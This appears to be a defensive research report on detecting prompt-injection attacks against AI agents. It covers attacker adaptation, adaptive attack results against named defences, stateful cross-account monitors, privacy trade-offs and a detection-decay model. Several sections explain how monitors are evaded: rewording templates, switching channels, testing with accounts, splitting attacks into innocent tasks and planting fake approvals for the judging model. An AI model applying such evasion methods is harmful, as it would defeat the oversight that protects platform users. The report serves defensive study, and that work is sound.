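|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | $13 |
| B | $12 | $8 |
| C | $25 | −$5 |

The attacker starts with disguise A. If the defender learns to flag A, the attacker switches to B and earns less. If the defender also learns to flag B, the attack no longer pays, even though C would still fool the monitor. A defender can therefore win without catching every possible attack. But if a new tool cuts the cost of C to $15, the attack becomes profitable again, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

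False alarms matter just as much. Suppose a platform has ten million conversations and 100 attacks a day, and every attacker uses disguise A. If 50 harmless conversations a day look the same, flagging A produces 150 alerts, and two-thirds of them are real. If 10,000 harmless conversations look the same, only about one alert in 100 is real, and the defender may decide not to flag A.

Spam made up a sixth of the mail in Dalvi and colleagues' test, so the filter could treat a disguise as suspicious without flagging much ordinary mail. When attacks are as rare as one in 100,000 conversations, anticipating the disguise is often not enough, because attackers can hide in any pattern that appears in even one in 1,000 harmless conversations.

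### Who finds out first

A thief who tries a stolen card online learns within seconds whether the payment went through. The defender may wait weeks for the label.

Suppose an attacker tries five variants a day, each with a 10 percent chance of getting past the monitor. On average, the first success takes ten tries, or two days. If labeling that attack takes three weeks, the attacker can repeat it for that long before the defender has an example to learn from.

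Attackers also need very little information from each attempt. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to disguise Android malware. After each attempt, the program learned only whether the detector had classified the app as malicious or harmless. Within 20 attempts per app, it got 78.8 percent of the malware past the detectors. When the researchers prepared the disguises against a different detector, without any feedback from the target detector, 43.3 percent got through.

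Withholding feedback would help a platform, but it wouldn't stop a capable attacker. It is also difficult, because blocking an action or asking the user to confirm it reveals that something looked suspicious.

The attacker's advantage is smaller for some attacks on agents. A user who attacks an agent directly sees its response immediately, but someone who plants instructions on a web page sees only whether money or data arrives. If nothing arrives, it may be because no agent visited the page, an agent ignored the text, or a monitor stopped the attack. The attacker could reduce this uncertainty by testing the instructions with an account on the same platform.

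### Four responses

**Replacing a blocked template.** Spammers repeatedly switched to new tricks once defenders had modified their filters to detect the old ones, as Dalvi and colleagues recount. A replacement injection may not need to be very original, since Liu found that detectors that catch most injections in one benchmark can miss most of those in another. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the security research team Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for constructing injections on live websites and found one page with 24 separate attempts. An attacker who uses many techniques at once needs only one to work, although 24 attempts also give a monitor 24 chances to notice the page.

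Attackers may move to a channel with weaker checks. Card fraud is the standard example. Chips made cards hard to copy for use in shops, and thieves turned to online and telephone purchases, where the chip offers no protection. Most European card fraud now involves remote payments, but online shopping also grew, so this doesn't show how much of the fraud moved because of chips.

Agents read many kinds of content, so attackers can switch to another kind when one is monitored. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals advertising tools that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Some invitations appear in a recipient's calendar before the recipient accepts them, so a platform that checks only the inbox could miss them. Attackers can also move to a different platform, which helps the platform they leave but may barely reduce the total harm.

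**Attackers can test what gets through.** The fraudsters who retry old attacks do this, and the malware experiment shows how well it can work. Failed attempts leave records, though, which is a risk to the attacker that Dalvi and colleagues' game leaves out. A defender can notice a burst of similar failures and suspect that somebody is looking for a gap, unless the attacker spreads the tests over many accounts and the monitor judges each conversation separately.

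**Imitating ordinary use.** The spammers who added innocent words were imitating ordinary mail. Fraudsters have less freedom; Tax and colleagues note that they can change the features a detector measures only through actions the website allows. A similar limit should apply to some features of an agent's behaviour. An attacker can easily reword an injection, but stealing a file still requires the agent to read it and send it somewhere. A monitor that scores actions should therefore be harder to evade than one that scores wording. Imitation can also reduce the damage, because a thief who keeps every payment small enough to look normal steals less with each one.

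### What happened when researchers adapted their attacks

Adaptive evaluations let the attacker change the attack in response to the defence, whereas most published tests use a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The table shows some of the prompt injection results, along with results from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which later tested a defence called Progent.

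| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | | 71% |
| Spotlighting | Markers around trusted text | About 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Agent trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| Progent | Enforcement outside the model | 4.2% | 2.6% |

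An attack on one of the four detectors succeeded only if it avoided detection and hijacked the agent, so the detectors' miss rates on these attacks were at least as high as the attacks' success rates.

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacks plenty of computing power, and gave those on detectors the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Most criminals lack these advantages. The researchers tested whether a defence can be broken, not the resources needed to break it, so their figures don't predict how many attacks would get past these detectors in ordinary use. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

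But keeping a defence secret may not help much. One of the 12 defences, MELON, relies partly on a prompt that the attacker is assumed not to know. Attacks on it succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 percent when the attacker had full knowledge. In a competition, more than 500 participants with limited information collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69 percent.

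*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) measured how well a probe that reads a model's hidden states detects injections. The probe caught every ordinary injection at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but 48 percent when the attacker had full access to the model and targeted the probe. The same attack lowered a separate text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5 to 60 percent. Two detectors that rely on different evidence may therefore compensate for each other when an attacker knows about only one. This probably helps less against an attacker who targets both, since Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of several detectors.

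Two defences did better, though in less demanding tests. The adaptive attack on Progent succeeded slightly less often than the standard one, but the researchers tried only one handwritten template. Progent's developers reported success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent for their own adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues found relatively low success rates for the adaptive attacks they tried on AgentWatcher, but warn that resisting strong ones is still very difficult.

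### Are real attackers slow, or have they not needed to adapt?

Google's scan of the public web, in contrast, found mostly crude injections. This may be because real attackers learn slowly and lack the skills of a research team, or because they have had no reason to improve.

Proofpoint favours the second explanation but calls it speculation. Criminals have changed their daily operations less than many security leaders expected, perhaps because deceiving people still works so well. Proofpoint also sees signs of change. Subscriptions to injection tools start at around $150 a month, and developers are refining the tools, which are still experimental.

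The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If attackers are slow to adapt, a new monitor should gradually become less effective, and its owners will have time to retrain it. If attackers have not needed to adapt, the monitor may work well until agents become worth robbing or the monitor starts to cost criminals money, and then get worse quickly.

The second explanation seems more likely. Spammers and card thieves changed their methods when defences began to hurt them. Skill doesn't seem especially scarce, since participants in the public competition on concealed injections produced thousands of successful attacks. People without that skill can also buy it through a subscription tool, which lowers the cost of a disguise as in the numerical example.

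The scan also makes attackers look cruder than they are, since it could miss injections with original wording and didn't cover private email. Some capable attackers may already be active. The crude injections found in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that a monitor trained on them will keep working.

### Keeping up with drift and resisting evasion

Defenders usually prepare a detector for adaptive attackers through adversarial training, which means generating disguised attacks and adding them to the training data. McFadden and colleagues tested whether this also helps with ordinary drift, and whether regular updates help against evasion. They used seven Android malware detectors and three years of later apps. Each monthly update added labels for 400 apps, chosen because the detector was unsure about them.

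The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, over the three years. It also shows how much disguised malware evaded the detector when the attacker had full access to it and when the attacker saw only its verdicts.

| Method | F1 over time | Got through, full access | Got through, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 27% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 50% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
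| Adversarial training at the start | 30% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates | 48% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Monthly updates that include disguised malware | 49% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly updates nearly doubled F1 but barely hindered the attacker, while adversarial training did the opposite. Ordinary updates after adversarial training undid part of its protection. McFadden and colleagues call the two goals "largely orthogonal", although the last row shows that a defender can achieve both by continuing to train on disguised malware. A monitor on an agent platform may therefore keep up with several months of changing traffic and still be easy to evade.

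The very low figures in the table are too optimistic because the attacker learned its methods at the beginning and never changed them. In a separate test, an attacker with full access got an average of 9.9 percent of malware past detectors hardened in the same way.

Giving the attacker new ways to modify an app made a much larger difference. McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors against half of the available modifications, then gradually gave the attacker the other half. The share of malware that got through rose from 8.7 to 91.3 percent. Adversarial training evidently protects best against the kinds of modification the defender has anticipated.

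The variety of the training attacks also mattered. Detectors trained on attacks from a second, more repetitive method missed 35.6 percent of that method's attacks and 62.4 percent of McFadden and colleagues' attacks.

### More training attacks, but not necessarily more protection

A study of agents gives similar evidence. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to generate injections against two small models. They then trained each model to resist the injections that had worked. PISmith produced more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, with 7,132 compared with 4,282 for Qwen3-4B, and 1,783 compared with 1,671 for Llama-8B.

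He and colleagues tested every trained agent on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack it had not seen in training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked. In reinforcement learning, the agent practises the tasks and receives a reward when it finishes them without obeying the injection. In fine-tuning on examples, it learns to copy recorded correct behaviour.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
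|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning on examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, correctly reports that agents trained on the bigger collection were easier to hijack in three of the four cases, but only the first difference is large. The two Llama collections are nearly the same size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of adding more attacks. Zorz also notes that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The comparison is between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made either of them easier to hijack.

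The evidence that the attacks were repetitive is stronger. He et al. used a language model to extract the underlying techniques from each collection, then had a language model rate how well those techniques explained a set of unseen attacks. For both tools, the rating stopped improving early, though the collections kept growing. Most of the later attacks were apparently new wordings of old techniques. Since this happened with both tools, repetition doesn't fully explain why PISmith's collection protected Qwen3-4B less well.

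The system built by He and colleagues rewards the attack generator for finding techniques that aren't yet in the collection. It also changes how the agent trains, so the results can't be credited to the variety of attacks alone. Zorz reports that fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average against the two small models. Attackers who could revise each injection about 250 times hijacked up to 10 percent of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way.

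Hardening can also make agents less useful. The standard training methods reduced the share of ordinary tasks Llama-8B completed from 40 percent to between 15 and 30 percent, perhaps because the agent learned to stop whenever a text looked suspicious. After training with He and colleagues' system, Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 percent.

### Continuous updating at Google

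Google treats hardening as a permanent process. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how the company protects the Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs:

1. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and public disclosures.
2. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and add it to a catalogue.
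3. A program generates variants of the attacks in the catalogue.
4. Google uses the variants to retrain its detectors, revise the prompts of its language-model defences and harden Gemini itself.
5. It simulates attacks with and without each improvement to measure the effect.

Retraining takes time, so Google also uses "point fixes", such as a new rule that blocks a particular text pattern. These shorten how long a newly discovered attack works, but an attacker can respond by replacing the template. Other fixed defences, such as asking the user for confirmation or restricting which tools an agent can use in sequence, don't depend on the attacker's wording and should last longer.

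Gavish says that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks but gives no figures. Google tests its defences on some generated variants that it keeps out of training. But these variants come from the same catalogue as the training examples, so a good result mainly shows that the defences recognise new versions of known attacks. A stricter test would leave whole techniques out of training. Counting the distinct techniques in the catalogue would also help, because generating more variants of the same few could repeat the problem that He and colleagues found.

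## Linking conversations and accounts into campaigns

Attackers who find a technique that works usually repeat it, and the repetition can expose them even if each conversation looks harmless. One agent buying a $3 developer key is ordinary, but if agents working for six unrelated users all buy the same key after reading the same page, something is probably wrong with the page. A stateful monitor can detect this because it keeps records of earlier conversations, including other users', and uses them to evaluate each new one.

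### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a platform has linked six conversations because the agents in them all read the same page. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that either all six are attacks or all six are harmless, and that the odds of an attack are 1 in 100,000. The monitor looks for a weak signal, such as a message to a new recipient, which appears in every attack and in a tenth of harmless conversations. The signal is therefore ten times likelier in an attack, and each independent case multiplies the odds by ten:

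odds after n cases = 1/100,000 × 10ⁿ

One case raises the odds to 1 in 10,000, which is still far too low to act on, but six cases raise them to 10 to 1.

On the example platform with ten million conversations a day, this signal would raise a million false alarms a day if the monitor judged every conversation separately. If the monitor judged them in groups of six, fewer than two of the roughly 1.7 million harmless groups a day would show the signal in all six conversations. The 100 daily attacks would make up about 17 groups, and all of those would show it throughout.

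The calculation only works if harmless conversations in a group show the signal independently, and often they don't. Thousands of people may copy the same prompt from a blog, or a company may give all its staff a template that ends with emailing a report to a new client. If one conversation in such a group shows the signal, the other five will too, so they add no evidence. The table shows how the odds change when some harmless groups share a template.

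| Harmless groups that share a template | Harmless groups with six signals | Odds that a group with six signals is a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 | Nearly even |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| All | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even if only one harmless group in 100 shares a template, most of the gain disappears. A platform doesn't need labels to measure how often harmless users act alike, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless.

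The platform also has to link conversations by something other than the signal. If it takes all the conversations that show the signal and divides them into groups of six, every group will have six signals whether or not the conversations are part of an attack.

### Devices, payment details and dense groups

Fraud departments have long linked accounts through details that thieves find inconvenient to change. A ring of thieves may use one phone or computer for many stolen cards, often in a short burst. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, tested this link on a public set of online payments:

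1. The system combines the device model, operating system, browser, screen resolution and two other fields into a fingerprint.
2. It turns the fingerprint into a hash, a scrambled code that is the same every time the same device appears.
3. For each hash, it counts how many earlier payments turned out to be fraudulent or genuine.
4. It uses those counts to adjust the score of a new payment from the same device.

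Rings made 300 fraudulent payments during the test period. The main model caught 157 of them, and adding the device counts raised this to 170 with almost no extra false alarms. The gain is small mainly because the counts depend on confirmed fraud. Even with a one-day confirmation delay, 78 percent of the ring payments came before anybody had confirmed the ring, and with a seven-day delay this rose to 89 percent.

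Bourla also divided the data among simulated banks that shared their hashes and counts. With ten banks, 39 ring payments came after another bank had already confirmed the ring. Banks working alone caught 19 of these, while banks using the shared counts caught 28. Sharing no longer helped when the rings changed devices.

An agent platform gets its labels later than a bank, if it gets them at all, so it needs links that work before anybody has confirmed an attack. One option is to look at the shape of the connections. Investigators can draw each account as a point and join two points when the accounts have a device, card or address in common. *Quick survey of graph-based fraud detection methods* (2019) explains that bursts of repeated activity create a dense group of connections, which stands out from the sparser pattern of normal use. *No Place to Hide* (2018) measures the density of a group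 as

density = (sum of link weights + sum of member weights) / number of members

If density counts only links, each with a weight of 1, four accounts that share a card have six links and a density of 6/4, or 1.5. Ten accounts that share a card have 45 links and a density of 4.5. A larger group therefore stands out more, even though every pair in both groups has the same connection.

But 100 students on one university network would have a density of 49.5. A link should count for less when many honest people share it, so a shared network might get a weight of 0.01 and a shared card a weight of 1. The type of activity helps too. *Dupin* (2025), which describes a system developed with the delivery and payments company Grab, distinguishes small groups that repeat the same transactions from the looser communities of ordinary customers and merchants. The repetitive groups may be abusing coupons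 or rebates.

### Twenty-four thousand linked accounts

AI companies use similar links against people who open many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Anthropic, they wanted to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. This case involves copying a model rather than manipulating an agent against its user.

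The accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times. For Moonshot, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also used IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

The text of a single request often revealed nothing. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-supported insights, as many honest customers might. But hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The operators tried to hide such patterns, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

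The accounts in this case were probably easier to link than those in most manipulation campaigns would be. They averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the copying needed that volume to be useful. Somebody trying to redirect the payment of one large invoice may need only a few conversations. Anthropic also doesn't say how many accounts it linked by mistake or how many it missed.

### When the attacker has no account

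An indirect injection may leave no attacker's account, device or payment card to trace, and the users whose agents read it have nothing to do with each other. Their conversations are linked by the page or document that the agents read, or by the wording of the hostile text.

The simplest way to link conversations is by a web page that their agents all read. Suppose that one in 500 agents doing research on software makes a payment, and that 40 of these agents read the same online manual. The platform would expect 0.08 payments among them. If four of them pay, the platform has a strong warning without having to understand the page, since chance alone would produce four or more payments on only about one such page in 600,000.

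Harmless pages can also produce this pattern. Many agents may pay after reading the genuine manual of a paid service because their users asked them to subscribe. This is the shared template problem again, and the platform can only resolve it by comparing each payment with the user's request. A platform whose agents read millions of pages should also expect a few of those pages to look this suspicious by chance.

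Wording can link separate pages and documents, including copies of the same poisoned CV. This is promising because a few templates account for most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found. They treated texts as one template if the words overlapped by more than 75 percent. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. But 144 templates appear only once, so a search for repeated wording would never link them to anything.

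A template shared across pages doesn't prove a shared author or a hostile purpose, so a match in wording should prompt a closer look at what the agents did. The evidence is stronger if the pages also direct money or data to the same place. An attacker can reword a page quickly, but stolen money still has to reach an account the attacker controls.

Once a platform has found a link, it can often keep using it. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of pages where they had found injections in October 2025. Injections were already present in 93 percent of the pages with a copy from three months earlier, 77 percent of those with a copy from six months earlier, and 66 percent of those with a copy from a year earlier. These figures probably overstate how long a new injection will last, because a single snapshot includes long-lived pages more often than short-lived ones. Site operators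 placed most of these injections, and a thief's page may disappear sooner.

### Linking attacks on separate agents

In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company can link one attacker's injections across different agents. In their example, a coding agent, a customer-support agent and a data-analysis agent each receive a reworded version of the same attack. The agents share no memory, but all their traffic passes through a common gateway that records prompts, tool calls and timing.

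The method gives every pair of conversations a similarity score:

similarity = 0.6 × structure + 0.4 × style

The structure measure compares the order of tool calls and what the agent did after a call failed. The style measure compares short character sequences in the prompts. Park and colleagues also measured timing, but it got a weight of zero because it didn't help.

On generated conversations, 70 percent of them harmless, the method had an AUC of 0.82 for telling pairs from the same campaign apart from unrelated pairs. Linking conversations by the similarity of their ordinary risk scores gave an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than chance. Two unrelated attacks can both score 0.9, so a platform can't link attacks if it stores only the scores.

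Some of the 0.82 AUC comes from the subject of the attack. The AUC fell to 0.60 when Park and colleagues compared only attacks with the same kind of goal, and also when they compared one attacker writing in two styles with two attackers writing in the same style. In tests with two real agent frameworks, the AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71. Harmless conversations also formed clusters, because people who do the same kind of work use their agents in similar ways.

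True links are rare among pairs of alerts, just as attacks are rare among conversations. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, the example platform's 1,090 daily alerts form about 594,000 pairs. If the 90 real alerts came from 15 campaigns of six, only 225 pairs, or about one in 2,600, would be from the same campaign. Park and colleagues sensibly recommend using the method to suggest groups of conversations for analysts to read together, rather than to block anything automatically.

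### Choosing what to remember

A seemingly simpler method is to give a language model all the conversations and ask it to find the campaigns. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with attacks spread over several sessions. In one example, the agent lists files in the first session, reads a configuration file in the second, summarises its passwords in the third, and sends a "report" to an outside address in the fourth.

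One monitor read each session separately, and another read the complete log of incoming messages in order. Both lost about half their recall on the harder of two sets of scenarios, which included attacks that no single session would reveal. The second monitor missed attacks even though it had the evidence, since the complete log fit easily into the model's context window. A third monitor kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments and passed them to the same model, and its recall held up on both sets. The result is preliminary because each set had only 54 scenarios and all the monitors used models from one company.

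*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested the same idea on single users. Its method kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most recent requests instead worked poorly when harmless requests greatly outnumbered harmful ones, because the harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of memory. The method assumes that the platform can trace all of an attacker's requests to one stable account.

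### A monitor that reads across accounts

A later paper from the same group, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption. It cites a real case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, such as mapping a system or checking login details. Anthropic discovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

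The researchers built a similar attack to test their monitor. A supervising model receives a hacking exercise, divides it into tasks that sound like ordinary engineering, and gives each task to an agent in a separate account. On ten hard exercises, the supervising model solved none alone and about 37 percent using the disguised tasks. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

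Their stateful monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. **Join a cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
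4. **Accumulate suspicion.** Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, whichever accounts they came from.
5. **Escalate.** If the new request looks suspicious by itself, or if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a second language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations. It then allows or refuses the request.

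For example, suppose a platform refuses any request with a score above 0.8 and escalates a cluster when its five highest scores total at least 2. (These numbers are invented.) Five accounts send related requests that score 0.45 each. None would be refused on its own, but their scores total 2.25, so the platform escalates all five to the second model.

The second model is instructed to treat similar suspicious steps in different sessions as strong evidence, and repetition within one session as weaker evidence. It is also instructed not to refuse a request just because the request mentions security flaws.

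The system stays fast because it compares each new request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every stored conversation. For about 99 percent of requests, the delay was close to that of the ordinary monitor. Most of the extra delay affected the few requests that reached the second model.

### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attack tasks in recorded conversations with coding and web agents. They used ten or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, in one case hiding 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. They repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

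| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attacks | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 times the attacks | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times the attacks | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times the attacks | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 times the attacks | Ordinary | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 times the attacks | Stateful | 85% | 4.3% |

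With the larger background, the stateful monitor could catch 85 percent of campaigns while refusing about half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary monitor.

It also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. In the slowest cases, the attacker completed about 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor. Part of this difference comes from catching more campaigns, because a missed campaign is counted as detected at its last step. Detection after 25 steps is still too late to prevent damage done by an early step.

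Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the comparisons for the two backgrounds use different false refusal rates. But recall is clearly lower against the larger background, and the advantage could plausibly shrink because, with more harmless conversations, more will happen to resemble an attack and can displace the real evidence from among a cluster's most suspicious members.

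Attacks may make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of the test data. If a platform has 100 attacks among ten million conversations a day, harmless conversations outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to 1, a thousand times the highest ratio tested. At a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, the platform would refuse about 150,000 harmless conversations a day. The test therefore supports the idea of combining evidence, but this version would be much too disruptive if it judged all of a large platform's traffic. It might be usable on a small share of traffic selected by an earlier filter.

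Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, and could see all its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts, and the monitor improved as they found weaknesses. Early versions sometimes split one attack between neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms.

The testers also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor flagged people developing ordinary jailbreaks more often as they tried more variants across sessions and accounts. A longer history within a single conversation helped only up to a point.

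Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested clustering monitors in November 2026 (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*). The monitors stopped nearly all standard repeated attacks, but attackers who adapted to them mostly got through.

### What carries over to hijacked agents

Brown and colleagues tested their design on users who misuse agents. Outsiders who hijack agents are a different problem, but several parts of the design should still apply. A platform can store the most suspicious cases from many accounts, let moderate scores add up, and run the expensive model only on the few groups that pass a threshold.

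Clustering the outside text that agents read would make more sense than clustering entire conversations. An embedding of the entire conversation would mostly reflect what the user wanted, so conversations with a recruiter's agent and an accountant's agent would land in different clusters even if both agents had read the same injection. The page the text came from and the action that followed should also be recorded.

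The platform would also have to block the page or the payment recipient instead of suspending accounts, since the account holders are the victims.

A model that reads suspicious text from many conversations is also a target. The testers tried to influence the second model by planting false approvals and fake monitor results in their conversations, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82 percent). Azarafrooz warns that harmless fragments from several sessions can form an injection once a monitor joins them. The second model should therefore have no tools, so that an attacker who fools it can hide an attack but can't use it to start a new one.

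### The privacy cost

To compare users, a platform has to store and analyse the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Some contain medical details, business plans or private mail. An ordinary monitor also processes these conversations, but it can delete each one when it ends. A stateful monitor keeps the ones it flags as suspicious. When attacks are rare, nearly all alerts are false, so most of the conversations it keeps will come from honest users.

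One reply is to show staff only summaries of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic uses for this purpose. It has four layers of protection:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information.
2. The tool groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details.
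4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. The tool also revealed a campaign in which a network of automated accounts used Claude to write spam for search engines. The network wasn't apparent from individual conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts.

The minimum group size protects privacy but hides small campaigns. If the tool discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, it will never show the group of six from the earlier calculation. Summaries alone also can't stop an attack, because to ban a network, somebody has to identify its accounts, which then lose the privacy protection.

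Researchers disagree about how well these layers work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool and identified the person's illness for up to 65 percent of the target chats. The chats were artificial, and the attacker already knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. Fewer chats were vulnerable when the tool analysed a larger collection.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions use it to study how people use Claude. It also commissioned a further privacy audit, in which the testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not assume an attacker as capable as the one they consider. They doubt that any combination of informal protections is enough without a mathematical guarantee.

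Another approach is to compare fingerprints instead of text, as Bourla's simulated banks did with devices. Exact hashes don't work for prompts, because changing one word changes the whole hash. Embeddings tolerate rewording, but researchers have shown that an outsider can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, propose a compromise for companies such as Microsoft, whose separate AI services may not share users' prompts with each other:

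1. When a service flags a prompt as a possible injection, it removes names, account numbers and other personal data.
2. It turns the remaining text into an embedding.
3. It reduces each number in the embedding to a single bit, 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not.
4. It flips some of the bits at random and sends the result to the other services.

The probability of keeping a bit unchanged is

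p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where a larger α means less noise and less privacy. With α = 2, the service keeps about 88 percent of the bits. Other services make fingerprints of their own prompts in the same way and count how many bits differ, so two versions of one attack still match fairly well. Gill and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for an older method of fingerprinting text. In a larger test meant to resemble a company's real traffic, the system linked attacks correctly 79 percent of the time, about 93 percent as often as it would have without the privacy protection.

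A service shares a prompt's fingerprint only after flagging the prompt. If each part of a campaign looks harmless, no service flags anything or warns the others. Lowering the threshold for sharing would help find such campaigns, but it would also spread fingerprints of many more prompts from honest users.

Limits on storage and access can reduce the harm under any of these designs. Park and colleagues note that their style fingerprints can reveal how a person or team writes. They recommend keeping fingerprints only as long as the system needs them for comparison, deleting harmless ones first, restricting who can see them, and comparing them across customers only under explicit rules.

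A platform can link indirect injection attacks less intrusively when they come from public web pages. It can store the page's address, the hostile text, the recipient of any payment and the number of agents affected, without keeping anything a user wrote. This doesn't work for private emails and documents, because the text that links the attacks may appear alongside the user's own correspondence.

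## Estimating how fast a monitor loses its detection rate

A monitor that learns from labels is at a disadvantage against a new technique until somebody confirms a case and the platform retrains the monitor. The harm from this delay depends on how long attackers keep using the technique. A month's delay matters little if they use it for a year, but if they drop it after two weeks, the monitor learns to recognise an attack that no longer occurs.

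Platforms don't publish monthly detection rates for attacks on agents, so the estimate below comes from a model built for this report. The model is simple enough to check by hand, but many of its inputs come from other fields and some are guesses.

### The decay model

The model uses five numbers:

- L, the number of days that attackers use an attack family
- D, the label delay in days
- T, the number of days between retrainings
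- r_known, the detection rate for families that are in the training data
- r_new, the detection rate for families that are not

The average detection rate follows in four steps:

1. A new family appears on day 0, and the label for its first attack arrives on day D.
2. The next retraining may come immediately or up to T days later, so the average wait is T/2. The monitor therefore learns the family on day D + T/2, on average.
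3. If the family produces the same number of attacks every day, the share that comes before the monitor has learned it is f = (D + T/2) / L.
4. The monitor catches r_new of those attacks and r_known of the rest, which gives

average detection rate = r_known × (1 − f) + r_new × f

Step 3 works only for families that last longer than D + T, the longest possible wait. A family that ends before day D is new to the monitor throughout, so f is 1. For a lifetime L between D and D + T, only some retrainings come in time, and f = 1 − (L − D)² / (2TL).

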